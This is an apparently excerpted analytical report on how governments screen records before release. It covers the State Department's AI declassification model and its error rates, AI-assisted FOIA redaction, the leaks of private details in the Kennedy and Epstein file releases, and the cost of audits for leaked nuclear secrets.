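The following estimates of the number of leaks use the department's figures, but the calculations are not the department's. Reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the model's clearances in a sample of 2,037 cables, so they would have exempted about ten. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of disagreement is about 0.24% to 0.90%. The retrained model cleared roughly 110,600 cables, of which reviewers would have exempted an estimated 540, with a range of 260 to 1,000. Among the approximately 97,200 cables that the department declassified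 on the model's prediction, the estimate is about 480, with a range of 230 to 880. Even if reviewers had agreed with every clearance in the sample, the upper 95% confidence limit, by the rule of three, would have been about 160 errors among the 110,600.

A few hundred errors matter here because there were not many exempt cables to find. People exempted about 2% of the collection, or roughly 2,400 cables. If another 480 should have been exempt, the model and the reviewers together missed about one exempt cable in six. This figure is rough because the 2% is rounded and not every disagreement is an error by the model.

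Stehle and colleagues give the final accuracy as 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. For the 97,200 cables, that means between zero and about 1,900 errors. The upper figure is nearly as large as the number of cables people exempted.

The errors may also be unevenly spread. In the first round, reviewers disagreed with only one or two of the 1,587 clearances they checked. The retrained model then cleared about 37,700 more cables, most of which had been too ambiguous for the first model to classify. If the error rate among the original clearances stayed at about 0.1%, the rate among the new ones would have to be above 1% to produce the second round's result. The department could have checked this by sampling the newly cleared cables separately.

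### Why the published accuracy figures differ

Officials and news outlets have given several accuracy figures for the model, some of which measure different things. Charlston reported that the model was correct on 99.29% of the 1997 cables it cleared and 81.43% of those it exempted. The department's figure of 98.97% combines both groups. In its annual freedom of information report for 2023, the department said the model agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time, but it didn't give a breakdown.

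The lowest figure, 96%, may be a mix-up. Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, told the advisory committee that the model had achieved "something around 96% agreement with human reviewers", and Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* repeated this. The only number close to 96% on the slide she was presenting was 96.53%, the score for declassifying everything, so she may have quoted that instead of the model's score.

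Another common figure is 97%, which appears in the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*. The Partnership runs the course on which Stein developed his proposal, and it reports that the system cost $400,000 and cut staff time by around 60%. If 97% describes agreement across all cables, it isn't impressive, because people exempted 2% of the cables from 1998, and clearing every cable would have matched 98% of the final decisions.

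None of these figures measures recall, the share of exempt cables that the model identified. The public would learn more from the number of exempt cables that the model cleared and the total number of exempt cables, both of which the department could estimate from its own samples.

### What agreement does not prove

A model trained to copy reviewers' decisions also copies their mistakes, and a test against those decisions counts the mistakes as correct. The department saw signs of this during the pilot. David Kirby, who manages its electronic archive, said that staff had shown reviewers the 1997 cables on which the model's decision differed from the earlier reviewer's. In many cases the reviewers agreed with the model's decision. Kirby suggested that a 2% error rate for the model might therefore be better than the human rate.

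He may be right, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers knew the cables were in dispute, and from Kirby's description they seem to have known which answer was the model's, so some may have deferred to the model. A fairer test would have hidden the source of each decision and included some cables on which the model and the earlier reviewer had agreed.

Automation bias could affect the live checks too. Kirby explained that the department runs the model before reviewers begin, so they see the cables already sorted into groups. They can open any cable, but a reviewer who opens one from the cleared group knows that the model cleared it and that nearly all the others in the group are harmless. The experiments on rare targets suggest that such a reviewer will miss more than usual.

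The agreement figures cover only the department's own secrets. A cable may also contain information that belongs to another agency, which must then decide whether to release it. Stein said the model was not very good at spotting these cables because it had few examples to learn from. Reviewers have long used keyword searches to find them. The department also planned a final check for personal information before it put any cables online.

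Sensitivity can also change after training. Stein warned that material about a country might be harmless one year and delicate the next because of a new event. According to Charlston, the data scientists adjusted the model using a sample of 1998 cables that people had reviewed in March 2023, so that it would reflect current concerns and topics new in 1998. Each new year of cables would need the same adjustment.

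At the committee meeting, the lawyer Jason Baron, who had labelled the paragraphs in the Exemption 5 study, asked Stein about the scale of the errors. Baron pointed out that 98% accuracy on a million documents means 20,000 mistakes, and one of them could end up in the newspapers. Stein asked in reply whether the department should release nothing instead. He added that people make mistakes too, and admitted that he had no great answer.

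Besides refusing to release anything, the department could have people read more of the cables with middling scores. But Stein was right that the model should be compared with what would happen without it. With the same staff and no model, unread cables would pile up. They would either stay secret for longer or lose their classification automatically at the deadline. Stehle and colleagues say that failing to finish a year's review in time would be a national security risk.

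### The programme since 2024

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department had begun publishing declassified cables on its website, was trying the method on other kinds of files, and was designing a dashboard to monitor the model. It intended to keep using people to label training data, check samples, read cables the model could not classify with confidence, and notice when topics changed.

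Little has been published since then. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, sent its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) to Congress in May 2025. The report repeated the total of 450,000 and gave no error rate for any year of cables. It also describes an April 2024 conference discussion in which panellists agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors. It notes that there could be thousands of declassification errors a year even at "six sigma" accuracy. Six sigma is a manufacturing standard that usually means 3.4 defects per million, so a thousand errors at that rate would require about 300 million decisions. The department's measured rate of disagreement on cleared cables, about 4,900 per million, is more than a thousand times higher.

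Human checks will become harder to maintain as the volume grows. If people again decided 20% of the cables in a year with 650,000, they would have to read 130,000, more than the entire collection for 1998. The model would clear the other 520,000, and at the same rate of disagreement, a reviewer would have exempted about 2,500 of them. Classified email will be a bigger problem. Altamirano Rayo expected 12 million classified emails from 2018 alone to come up for review, and Stein thought a model built for cables would probably start to break down on emails with several kinds of attachment. Federal News Network reported that the department was nevertheless considering using the tool on email.

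The programme has also lost an independent audience, a committee of historians and other scholars that Congress established to advise the department on its historical records and their declassification. The committee had received regular briefings on the reviews, and eight members attended the session recorded in the Office of the Historian's *December 2024* (2024). It has since lost all its members in what the American Historical Association called an abrupt dismissal. The association wrote to the department to protest that the committee's legally required work had stopped. The members did not check individual cables, but they knew the records and could ask why a figure had changed, which an outsider who sees only the published numbers cannot do.

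### Removing names from French judgments

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, uses a machine-learning model to mark names and other details to hide before it publishes decisions. Staff check the marks in annotation software called Label, which the court has made public. French law opens court decisions to the public but requires courts to hide the names of private individuals first, whether they are parties or third parties. Courts must also hide other identifying details where publication could threaten someone's safety or privacy.

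A cable reviewer can look for reasons to keep a whole document secret, but almost everything in a judgment is publishable, and the screener has to find every mention of certain people. One missed mention is enough to identify a party. A court could report that its model finds 99% of these mentions and still miss at least one in about 18% of judgments that contain 20 of them, assuming the misses are independent.

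Repetition also makes many of these misses easy to repair. Once the model has found a surname in one paragraph, ordinary software can search for it in the rest of the judgment. The search won't catch a misspelled name, a nickname, or a description such as "the only dentist in the village", so a human reader needs to look for those.

Under the rule from the earlier calculations, a court with limited staff time would give priority to re-reading judgments where the model was unsure and those where a leak would do most harm, such as cases about children or sexual violence. It would also need to re-read a random sample of the routine judgments, because otherwise it would learn nothing about its errors in them. It should report the share of judgments with at least one missed name as well as the share of names missed, since the first figure is closer to the number of people exposed.

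### Proposed redactions in freedom-of-information requests

Answering a FOIA request is harder to automate than either of these tasks. The agency must find the relevant records, decide passage by passage which of nine exemptions apply, and black out only the exempt parts. In 2023 Stein said the State Department was not ready to let a model do this. He said software worked well on names and email accounts, but not on questions that need judgement, such as whether releasing an internal discussion would cause foreseeable harm.

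In September 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would use Google's AI tools to propose redactions. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* reports that Homeland Security planned to use AI on 100,000 to 140,000 requests, more than 10% of its total, by the end of that month. Staff would review the results before release. The plan's stated aim is to "significantly reduce" processing times.

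Whether this amounts to full review depends on what the staff read. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, describes employees reviewing the AI's recommendations. If they look only at the passages it proposes to black out, they can remove unnecessary redactions but will not see a name it failed to mark. Engadget reports that they review whole cases to make sure the requester receives "accurate and complete" information, which could include reading the unmarked text. The two procedures would differ greatly in how long they take and how well they protect against leaks.

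Suppose there are 120,000 requests, the middle of the planned range, and each produces 20 pages. Reading all 2.4 million pages at one minute a page would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 24 people. Checking only the proposed redactions could take a small fraction of that time, so an office under pressure to save time has a reason to skip the rest.

Homeland Security received more than a million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with 245,572 pending, about 24,500 more than at the start, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. More than 600 of the specialists who process these requests have left the federal government since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from Homeland Security. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that this limits how carefully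 the remaining staff can check an AI's work.

Kunkler also expects the tools to withhold too much, because agencies already do and a model trained on their past responses will learn to do the same. The State Department's programme guarded against this by having people read every cable that the model marked to be kept secret. Staff at Homeland Security could do the same by judging each proposed redaction on its merits. But accepting a redaction takes less effort than working out whether the law allows it, and the Glasgow experiment suggests that reviewers get through documents faster when they agree with the machine.

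A tool can also withhold records before redaction begins. Customs and Border Protection uses a document-review platform called RelativityOne, which learns from reviewers' decisions and can then mark documents as relevant or irrelevant by itself. If it wrongly marks a document as irrelevant, the requester never receives it and has no redaction to challenge. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told FedScoop that the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems leaves out this ability to decide independently. He thinks this feature is the most likely to trigger a stricter review.

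Homeland Security has published little about how it controls such risks. Its inventory lists a planned tool for finding and redacting sensitive content as not "high-impact", which exempts the tool from some risk-management requirements. That label is questionable, because the tool could expose an asylum seeker's address if a reviewer overlooked a missing redaction. FedScoop found no description of risk management for RelativityOne in the inventory, and neither Engadget nor Yildirim reports an error rate for the Google tools.

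Other organisations use or are developing similar tools. The Interior Department uses Microsoft software to redact material that may be covered by attorney-client privilege, the Justice Department uses aiWARE to redact video, and the Department of Health and Human Services is building its own system, FRED. A prototype from the research organisation MITRE suggests redactions under at least three of the nine exemptions and leaves the decisions to people, according to *NBC News*, MITRE's summary of a news report about the tool. The National Archives has described a system that would search for records and redact them automatically, but a tight budget has slowed its work on AI tools, according to MuckRock, a news site that helps people file records requests.

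The legal writer Ronald Capaldi wants agencies to audit these systems and explain publicly how they use them. He also wants FOIA's trade-secret exemption clarified so that agencies cannot use it to hide a contractor's procedures, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*. For a basic audit, an agency could pick 3,000 pages at random, just before release, from as many different requests as possible. A second reviewer would read them without seeing which redactions the AI had proposed, which would take about 50 hours at a minute a page. The agency could then estimate how many pages still contained sensitive content after the first reviewer had approved them, and publish that number without revealing anything in the records.

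## Two failed releases, the Kennedy files and the Epstein files

In 2025 and early 2026, the US government published two large collections of records that people had demanded for years, and both exposed private details of living people. Both releases involved software with AI features, but nobody has shown that a model's mistake caused either leak.

### The Kennedy files

On 18 March 2025 the National Archives began posting its remaining files on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, about 63,000 pages in all. President Trump had announced the release a day earlier and promised that nothing would be blacked out. The Washington Post found more than 400 Social Security numbers in the files, many belonging to people who had worked for congressional investigations in the 1970s. Americans use these numbers to prove their identity and open bank accounts, so a thief can use them to impersonate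 someone.

Three months later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a technology conference that AI had scanned the files in place of people reading every page. She described software that looked for material that should stay classified. A retired congressional aide's Social Security number is private but not classified, so if the software only had to find classified material, it could have worked perfectly and still let through all 400 Social Security numbers. Press reports at the time also described Justice Department lawyers checking files through the night before the release, so people apparently read at least some of the pages.

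Officials reportedly knew in advance that the release would expose personal data. If so, they chose to skip a check they knew was needed, and a better model would not have helped because nobody planned to act on what it flagged.

Checking the files for Social Security numbers would not have taken long. Ordinary software can search typed text for their fixed nine-digit pattern, though it would miss some numbers on faded or handwritten pages. People reading all 63,000 pages at one minute each would need 1,050 hours, or a week's work for about 26 people.

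### Six million pages and 500 reviewers

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for trafficking girls. Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act in November 2025. It gave the Justice Department 30 days, until 19 December, to publish its records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The act allowed the department to withhold details that would identify victims.

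The department missed the deadline. By 5 January it had published 12,285 documents, about 125,000 pages, and was still reviewing more than two million documents, according to Newsmax's *DOJ* (2026). The backlog at the end of December was 5.2 million pages, according to Faulders and Mallin's *DOJ seeks to enlist 400 attorneys to review more than 5M pages* (2025). The department reassigned lawyers from across the country to work on it. The effort had a "very rocky start", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’*.

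On 30 January the Department of Justice published more than three million further pages, along with about 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. In a letter to Congress that day, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), the department reported that more than 500 reviewers had taken part, and that it had collected over six million pages and released nearly 3.5 million. That is about 12,000 pages collected and 7,000 released per reviewer.

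The department has not published how many hours its reviewers worked, but the dates and page counts allow rough estimates of how long they had for each page.

| Assumptions | Pages per reviewer | Time per page |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 million pages within the legal deadline, 500 reviewers, 21 eight-hour days | 12,000 | 50 seconds |
| The backlog of 5.2 million in January, 400 reviewers, 18 eight-hour days | 13,000 | 40 seconds |
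| The same backlog, 500 reviewers, ten hours a day for 25 days without a break | 10,400 | 87 seconds |

These are averages, and the collection contained many duplicates that a reviewer could dismiss in seconds, leaving more time for the rest. But reviewers had to do much more than read. The Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), a nine-page memo of 4 January, required them to decide whether each document was relevant and check the names of third parties against a list of victims. They also had to black out addresses, phone numbers, medical details and much else, record the legal basis for each redaction, and list every government official or politically exposed person mentioned. The unaided reviewers in the Glasgow experiment got through about 125 words in 50 seconds.

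On paper, the review had several layers. A second group of 40 lawyers checked a sample of the first group's work and reported common errors to them. Prosecutors in New York and Florida also checked some of the files, including by searching for victims' names or other sensitive details.

### What leaked

Lawyers for the victims told the New York judges that the January release had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) describes nude photographs that showed the faces of possible victims, as well as readable names and email addresses. One woman said she had received death threats after 51 entries exposed her private banking information. The files also contained a jail worker's full Social Security number and date of birth.

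Two days after the release, the Wall Street Journal searched the published files for 47 victims' full names and found 43. More than two dozen of those names belonged to people who were minors when Epstein abused them. Several women's names appeared more than 100 times, according to the Journal's report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

Some of these leaks look like slips of attention. In a 2008 email about which victims to contact, reviewers blacked out ten names but left one visible in the middle of the list. In a set of more than 100 photographs of a young woman, they covered almost everything but left the last picture uncovered, and it showed her face.

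Other leaks occurred because reviewers redacted copies of the same document differently. Sisak and colleagues report that the Associated Press found several names blacked out in one version of a document but readable in another. Hundreds of people were working on overlapping files from several investigations, so one reviewer could protect a name that another released. Software that grouped near-identical copies could have shown reviewers these differences, or applied the safer decision to every copy until someone resolved the conflict.

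A third kind of failure was technical. Some redactions covered the text with a black box but left the words in the file, where a reader could reveal them by double-clicking. A reviewer who had found and marked every name correctly would still have leaked the names. A second reader who checked only the page on screen would have seen the black box and approved it.

In a letter to the judges, US attorney Jay Clayton blamed "technical or human error". The department withdrew several thousand documents and media files within days. It promised to take down anything a victim flagged and to repost a corrected version, ideally within 24 to 36 hours.

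This left the victims to do the screening themselves after the release. Their lawyer Brad Edwards said the department expected them to search millions of files for their own details and submit a link to each file that contained them, and some people had to send more than 100 links. He also said he had alerted officials within an hour of the release. By that Sunday, media outlets and people on social media had begun to publish some of the women's names.

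### Searching the finished files for known names

Edwards and his colleague Brittany Henderson had given the department a list of 350 victims on 4 December, eight weeks before the main release. To Vima reports they were alarmed that officials had not run a basic keyword search for those names to check the redactions.

The department's own documents show that it did use the names, so this criticism is partly wrong. According to the protocol, its review software highlighted listed names so that reviewers would notice them. For records covered by a New York court order, prosecutors also looked at every document in which a search had found a known victim's name, except files checked by the Florida team, which ran its own searches for sensitive victim information. But the Department of Justice does not describe a search of the whole collection after reviewers finished their redactions, and the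 Journal's findings suggest that either nobody ran one or nobody corrected what it found.

Highlighting a name before review helps only if the reviewer sees it, covers it and uses a redaction that removes the text. Searching the finished files for names tests the result of all three steps. The department added names to its guidance during the review as it talked to victims' lawyers, so reviewers who worked in the first weeks had an incomplete list. A search of the finished files with the final list would have covered their documents too.

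Such a search takes far less time than a second reading. If it had found 100 readable mentions of each of the 350 names, checking all 35,000 at one minute each would have taken 583 hours, or a little over an hour for each of the 500 reviewers. Rereading the 3.5 million released pages at one minute per page would have taken more than 58,000 hours. Some matches would have been to other people with the same name, and common names could have produced many such false alarms, but a reader can usually dismiss them quickly.

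The search would have caught only some of the leaks:

| Kind of leak | Would a search for listed names find it? |
|---|---|
| A listed name in typed text | Yes |
| A listed name in text hidden under a black box | Yes, if the search covers the file's text as well as the visible page |
| A misspelled name or a nickname | Only if someone adds that version to the list |
| A name in handwriting or in a photo of a driving licence | Often not |
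| A bank account or Social Security number | No, but a search for number patterns would find many |
| A face in a photograph | No |
| The name of a victim who is not on the list | No |

The Department of Justice knew about several of these limits. It warned reviewers in its protocol that highlighting could miss misspellings and did not work on images or Excel spreadsheets. Its *Epstein Library*, the website that holds the released files, has a notice that handwritten text may not be searchable. Reviewers also had to consider first names such as "Kate" and "Matt", which witnesses had used as pseudonyms at Maxwell's trial but were too common to put on the list.

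A search that finds no listed names therefore doesn't show that a release is safe. But the Journal's reporters found dozens of them in readable text using only the department's public search box, which was enough to show that the release wasn't ready. An agency that screens documents with a model could run the same check on the model's output, provided the search doesn't depend on the model. A plain text search can still find a name that the model missed because it misread the context.

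### Whether AI caused any of the leaks

The Justice Department told a judge in January that people were screening the Epstein files manually. According to a November 2026 sworn declaration in a lawsuit, they used Everlaw, a platform for reviewing legal documents that offers generative AI tools. It was unclear whether reviewers had used those tools. The declaration also described a second round of review, and the filings included instructions for applying redactions in batches, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026).

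If reviewers used Everlaw only to store, highlight and redact documents, the leaks are mainly evidence of what hurried people miss with simple software. If a model suggested which passages to black out, the release would also show how people check a model's work under pressure. The judge in the case, Emmet Sullivan, ordered the department to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions, by 1 December. That record could show what instructions reviewers received and which Everlaw features they used.

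One pattern in the leaks suggests that reviewers may have relied too much on the software's highlighting. Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority party's members on the House committee investigating the release, cite an email that lists 32 child victims with only one name blacked out. A 2016 list of victims in the Journal's report had the same flaw. A careful reviewer would have seen that every name on such a list needed protection, but one who trusted the software to highlight them all could have blacked out a single name if only that name matched the department's list. This would be automation bias caused by a search tool far simpler than a language model. The department has not explained how either document got through, so this is only a guess.

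### What the department withheld

The same review also withheld material it probably should have released. In December, before most of the reviewers joined, the department published a 119-page grand jury document with every page blacked out, as Axios' *Epstein survivors criticize DOJ for failure to release all files* (2025) notes.

Some redactions seem to contradict the Department of Justice's instructions. The department had told reviewers to leave Epstein's email addresses readable, but Katie Phang, the lawyer and journalist whose lawsuit produced the declaration about Everlaw, pointed to a document in which his address was blacked out. That redaction may be older than the review, because the department released some documents with redactions others had already made.

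Other redactions followed the instructions, which may have gone further than the law. The Act lists five grounds for withholding, such as protecting victims or an active investigation. The protocol quotes those five and adds others, including grounds for withholding the names of most government employees and legally privileged documents. The department reported in its letter that it had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages for privilege. A newsletter article, *OBJECTION*, argues that Congress authorised none of these additions, but concedes that the department has a serious argument that older privacy laws still apply. A machine that followed the protocol perfectly would have withheld all this material, and a test against the protocol would have counted every decision as correct.

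In June 2026, Judge Sullivan ordered the Justice Department to release several Epstein files without redactions or explain why it could not (CBS News, *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*). The department answered that its redactions were appropriate (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026).

The department also withheld all foreign-language pages, because first-level reviewers could not tell whether the Act covered them, and all files that its software could not open. This was safe for victims' privacy, but it kept back every harmless page in those categories. Translation software could at least have sorted the foreign-language pages for people to check. Sullivan ordered the department to start reviewing the foreign-language pages and later rejected its explanation for not having done so, and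 an appeals court refused in October to pause his order, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026).

Records that reviewers marked as duplicates or irrelevant are the hardest to check from outside. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, points out that the Act requires a written justification for every redaction, but a document tagged as a duplicate is never redacted, so nobody has to justify withholding it. Rye's example is victims' school records, which reviewers had to treat as irrelevant under the protocol. The Act's privacy exception would have protected the school records equally well and documented the decision.

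The department collected about 2.5 million more pages than it released. Some of these are privileged, in foreign languages or covered by the Act's exceptions. Many are surely duplicates, though the department's letter gives no figure for them and the label can be disputed. The department argued that it need not release agents' handwritten notes of FBI interviews because it had published the typed reports based on them. Sullivan ordered it to publish the notes, and the department appealed in November, according to *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes* (Jana, 2026). Handwritten notes can contain details that the typed report leaves out. An independent reader could estimate how often reviewers misused labels such as "duplicate" and "privileged" by checking a random sample of the withheld pages, without making any of them public.

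### Investigations and the victims' lawsuit

The Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised both kinds of error in a 137-page report on 10 November 2026. It found that the administration had missed deadlines, hidden the names of alleged co-conspirators, and exposed victims through "deficient redactions", according to Hindustan Times' *GOP-led House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*. Criticism from the president's own party is harder to dismiss as partisan, but the committee based its figure of nearly 100 women possibly exposed on an allegation by the victims' lawyers that thousands of redactions were missing, according to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Offers No Epstein Files Update 11 Months After Legal Deadline*. The department's inspector general is also auditing how the department carried out the law.

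Five of Epstein's victims have sued the government under the Privacy Act of 1974. On 24 November Virginia DeMarchi, a federal judge in California, allowed their claim to proceed because she found it plausible that the Justice Department had disclosed their information wilfully or intentionally (Varona, 2026, *DOJ Can't Dodge Claim It Outed Epstein Victims' Private Info*). She has not ruled that the department broke the law.

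The two sides explain the leaks differently. The government said that Congress had given it a "herculean task", that it had made some mistakes, and that it had given victims a way to request corrections. The victims allege that officials put speed ahead of their privacy and ignored or rejected requests to remove information, as IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* reports. DeMarchi noted that both accounts could be true.

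The deadline is only part of the explanation. The department released most of the files six weeks late, so it had already chosen to break the deadline to allow more time for review. One more day to search the finished files would have added little to that delay. DeMarchi also declined to treat the department's letter and protocol as settling disputed facts. Those documents describe the checks officials designed, and the lawsuits may show how closely reviewers followed them.

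### Why the leak rate is still unknown

Two days after the January release, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said the errors affected ".001 percent of all the materials". That would be about 35 of the 3.5 million pages. Some victims had to submit more than 100 links for their own details alone, so the figure cannot be right as a count of pages. He did not describe another way of counting.

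The several thousand withdrawals suggest a much higher rate. If they included 3,500 documents with one leaked page each, about 0.1% of the released pages had a leak, which is 100 times Blanche's figure. This estimate is also poor. The department took down documents as soon as a victim flagged them, before evaluating them, so some may have been harmless. Others probably had several pages with leaks, and nobody knows how many leaks remain unreported.

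The Journal's result is just as hard to convert into an error rate. If each victim's name appeared 250 times and reviewers missed 1% of the mentions at random, about 92% of the names would be readable somewhere in the files. That is close to the 43 of 47 (91%) the Journal found. Reviewers who missed 10% of the mentions could have produced a similar result if each name appeared only 25 times. A release can therefore expose nearly every victim even when reviewers redact most mentions of their names.

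Comparing the two failures with other releases would not produce a failure rate either. Reporters searched these files closely because Kennedy and Epstein are famous. A leak in an old trade file may go unnoticed for years, and a release that goes well seldom makes the news. Reports of failures also leave out how many sensitive items the screeners caught, so they are a poor basis for judging human or machine screening.

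The department could have checked whether the files were ready to release by reading a random sample just before publication. If 0.1% of pages contained a leak, a careful reader of 3,000 random pages would have found about three on average, with only a 5% chance of finding none. If Blanche's figure were correct, the same sample would have had a 97% chance of containing no leaks. Split among the 40 second-level lawyers, 3,000 pages is 75 each, and they probably read far more than that. If the pages they read were close to a random sample, they very likely saw leaks before the release. The department has not published how many leaks they found, or whether they drew a new sample after the first reviewers had made corrections.

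## Hazardous information, where one missed item can be too many

An error rate counts every leak equally, however much harm it does. Suppose an agency releases a million documents, including 1,000 that it should have withheld. If all 1,000 contain outdated phone numbers, the leaks do little harm. If one of them instead explains how to build a weapon, the error rate is still 0.1%, but that document could do far more harm than the other 999 together.

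To allow for this, the agency has to estimate harm separately for each kind of sensitive content and add up the results.

*expected harm = sum over all kinds of (items × share missed × harm per leak)*

Suppose that an ordinary leak does $2,000 of harm and a weapon-related one does $1 billion. Two machines screen the same collection:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensitive documents missed, of 20,000 | 200 (1%) | 1,000 (5%) |
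| Weapon-related documents missed, of 10, on average | 1 (10%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| Expected harm from ordinary leaks | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm from weapon-related leaks | $1 billion | $100 million |

Machine B leaks five times as many documents as machine A, but its expected harm is about a tenth as large. An agency that compared only total leaks would choose machine A. A test on the ten weapon-related documents might not reveal the mistake, because machine A has a 35% chance of catching all ten.

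Harm also depends on whether anyone finds the leaked document. Most released pages probably go unread, but an agency can't count on a dangerous one going unnoticed. The Department of Energy (1999) warned Congress that foreign states and terrorist groups "aggressively target" American nuclear weapon information.

### Harmless pieces that become hazardous together

Two documents that are harmless separately can be hazardous together. One file might name the army unit that guarded a secret depot, and another might give the unit's address. A reviewer who read either file alone could reasonably clear it. The Department of Energy calls assembling a secret from such pieces "mosaic and compilation".

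Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, shows how easily redacted information can be recovered from other public documents. Burr is an analyst at the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified records. Government reviewers had blacked out the American missile totals in a 1967 State Department memo, and he filled in several of them from annual reports that defence secretaries had published at the time. He also compared the 1999 and 2006 releases of a 1964 Pentagon memo. Reviewers had removed different passages from each release, so anyone who has both can read more of the memo than either set of reviewers intended.

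In these examples the missing facts were already public or harmless, but the same methods work on real secrets. Checking documents one at a time will not stop people from piecing secrets together, however accurate the checkers are, because every decision to release may be correct. Checkers also cannot review every combination, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and working out some secrets takes three or more documents.

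Agencies can still reduce the risk by giving related files to the same reviewer and using software to compare a new release with earlier versions of the same document. Neither measure covers information that another agency, a foreign government or a newspaper has published. The argument that pieces of information could be combined can also justify too much secrecy, since almost any fact might be the last one needed. It is more convincing when the agency can describe the combination it fears.

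### The law on nuclear secrets

In 1998 Congress decided that agencies should check every page of old records that might contain nuclear secrets before declassifying them. The law covers Restricted Data, which is mainly about how nuclear weapons work, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The second class is mainly about the weapons' use, such as how many there were and where the military stored them.

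An agency may not declassify a record until it has reviewed it "on a page-by-page basis" for both classes of nuclear information. If it finds either, the record must stay secret until the energy secretary and the head of the agency agree that it is suitable for release. Records are exempt if they are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information, judged by criteria in a plan from the Energy Department and the National Archives. According to the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, Congress later extended the rule to records that agencies had cleared before the law took effect. The rule then became known as the Kyl-Lott amendment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protection Against Inadvertent Release*.

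Congress moved the law to another part of the federal code in December 2025 and kept the page-by-page requirement. The current text, *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, doesn't explicitly require a person to read the pages, but it does require the plan to cover how far agencies will use automated tools. If a model reading each page counted as review, protection would depend on how well the model recognised nuclear information. Otherwise, agencies could let a model clear records that no person had read only in collections that qualify for the exception.

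### Audits of pages already released

The Energy Department also sent staff to the National Archives to look for nuclear secrets in records that other agencies had opened. In the first audit, they examined 948,000 pages and found nuclear information in documents totalling about 14,890 pages. The next two audits were much larger, according to the department's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) and *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001).

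Other audits found classified pages at very different rates. *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006) describes an audit that found 115 among more than 150,000 pages. In another, the Department of Energy found nine in 2.6 million pages of microfilm. The department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) lists 1,193 among about four million.

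| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 1999 | 52 million | 40 | 0.8 |
| Third, 2001 | 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| Nineteenth | More than 150,000 | 115 | Up to 770 |
| Report on microfilm records | 2.6 million | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-fifth, 2007 | 4 million | 1,193 | 296 |

The first audit is not in the table because its figure of 14,890 appears to include the harmless pages of the affected documents. The rate varies about a thousandfold among the other audits, probably because the auditors did not choose pages at random. By 2001 they were trying to identify the groups of files most likely to contain nuclear information. The figures therefore do not give a leak rate for declassified records in general or support the department's 2007 claim that training was reducing the rate of mistakes.

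The early auditors can't have read most of the pages closely. The department had 15 reviewers on the work in January 1999 and 44 by November. Even if all 44 had worked 2,000 hours that year, they would have had about six seconds for each of the 52 million pages. They may have skimmed the files or skipped boxes that seemed unlikely to contain secrets, and either way they could have missed some.

Some leaks would have been easy to prevent. In the first report, four of the five groups of files contained at least some correctly marked nuclear records, so anyone who opened those folders and knew the markings could have seen the warning. Later leaks were harder to spot. Markings were faulty on 225 of the 288 documents in the third report and 307 of the 515 in the twenty-fifth, and a search for the standard labels would probably have missed many of these.

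The audits were most useful when they caught mistakes before release. By November 1999, the auditors had stopped the release of about 2,250 documents (22,500 pages) that other agencies had wrongly declassified. Withdrawing pages that have been public for years is less effective, and three of the documents in the third report had already appeared on the internet. In the first audit, however, the department had compelling evidence of only one case of a researcher obtaining and using the leaked information, which concerned where the United States had placed weapons in the early 1950s.

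### The cost of looking at every page

According to Burr, by August 2006 the Energy Department had spent $22 million, surveyed more than 200 million released pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them. It withdrew about one page in 30,000, at a cost of $3,313 per withdrawn page.

By the cost rule from the earlier calculations, the work was worthwhile if withdrawing an average page prevented more than $3,313 of harm. A page that would help someone build a bomb could cause far more harm than that. But most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, and Aftergood notes that the most common leaks were the locations of historical storage depots. An average over such different pages is a poor measure of the programme's value, just as an average error rate is a poor measure of its risk.

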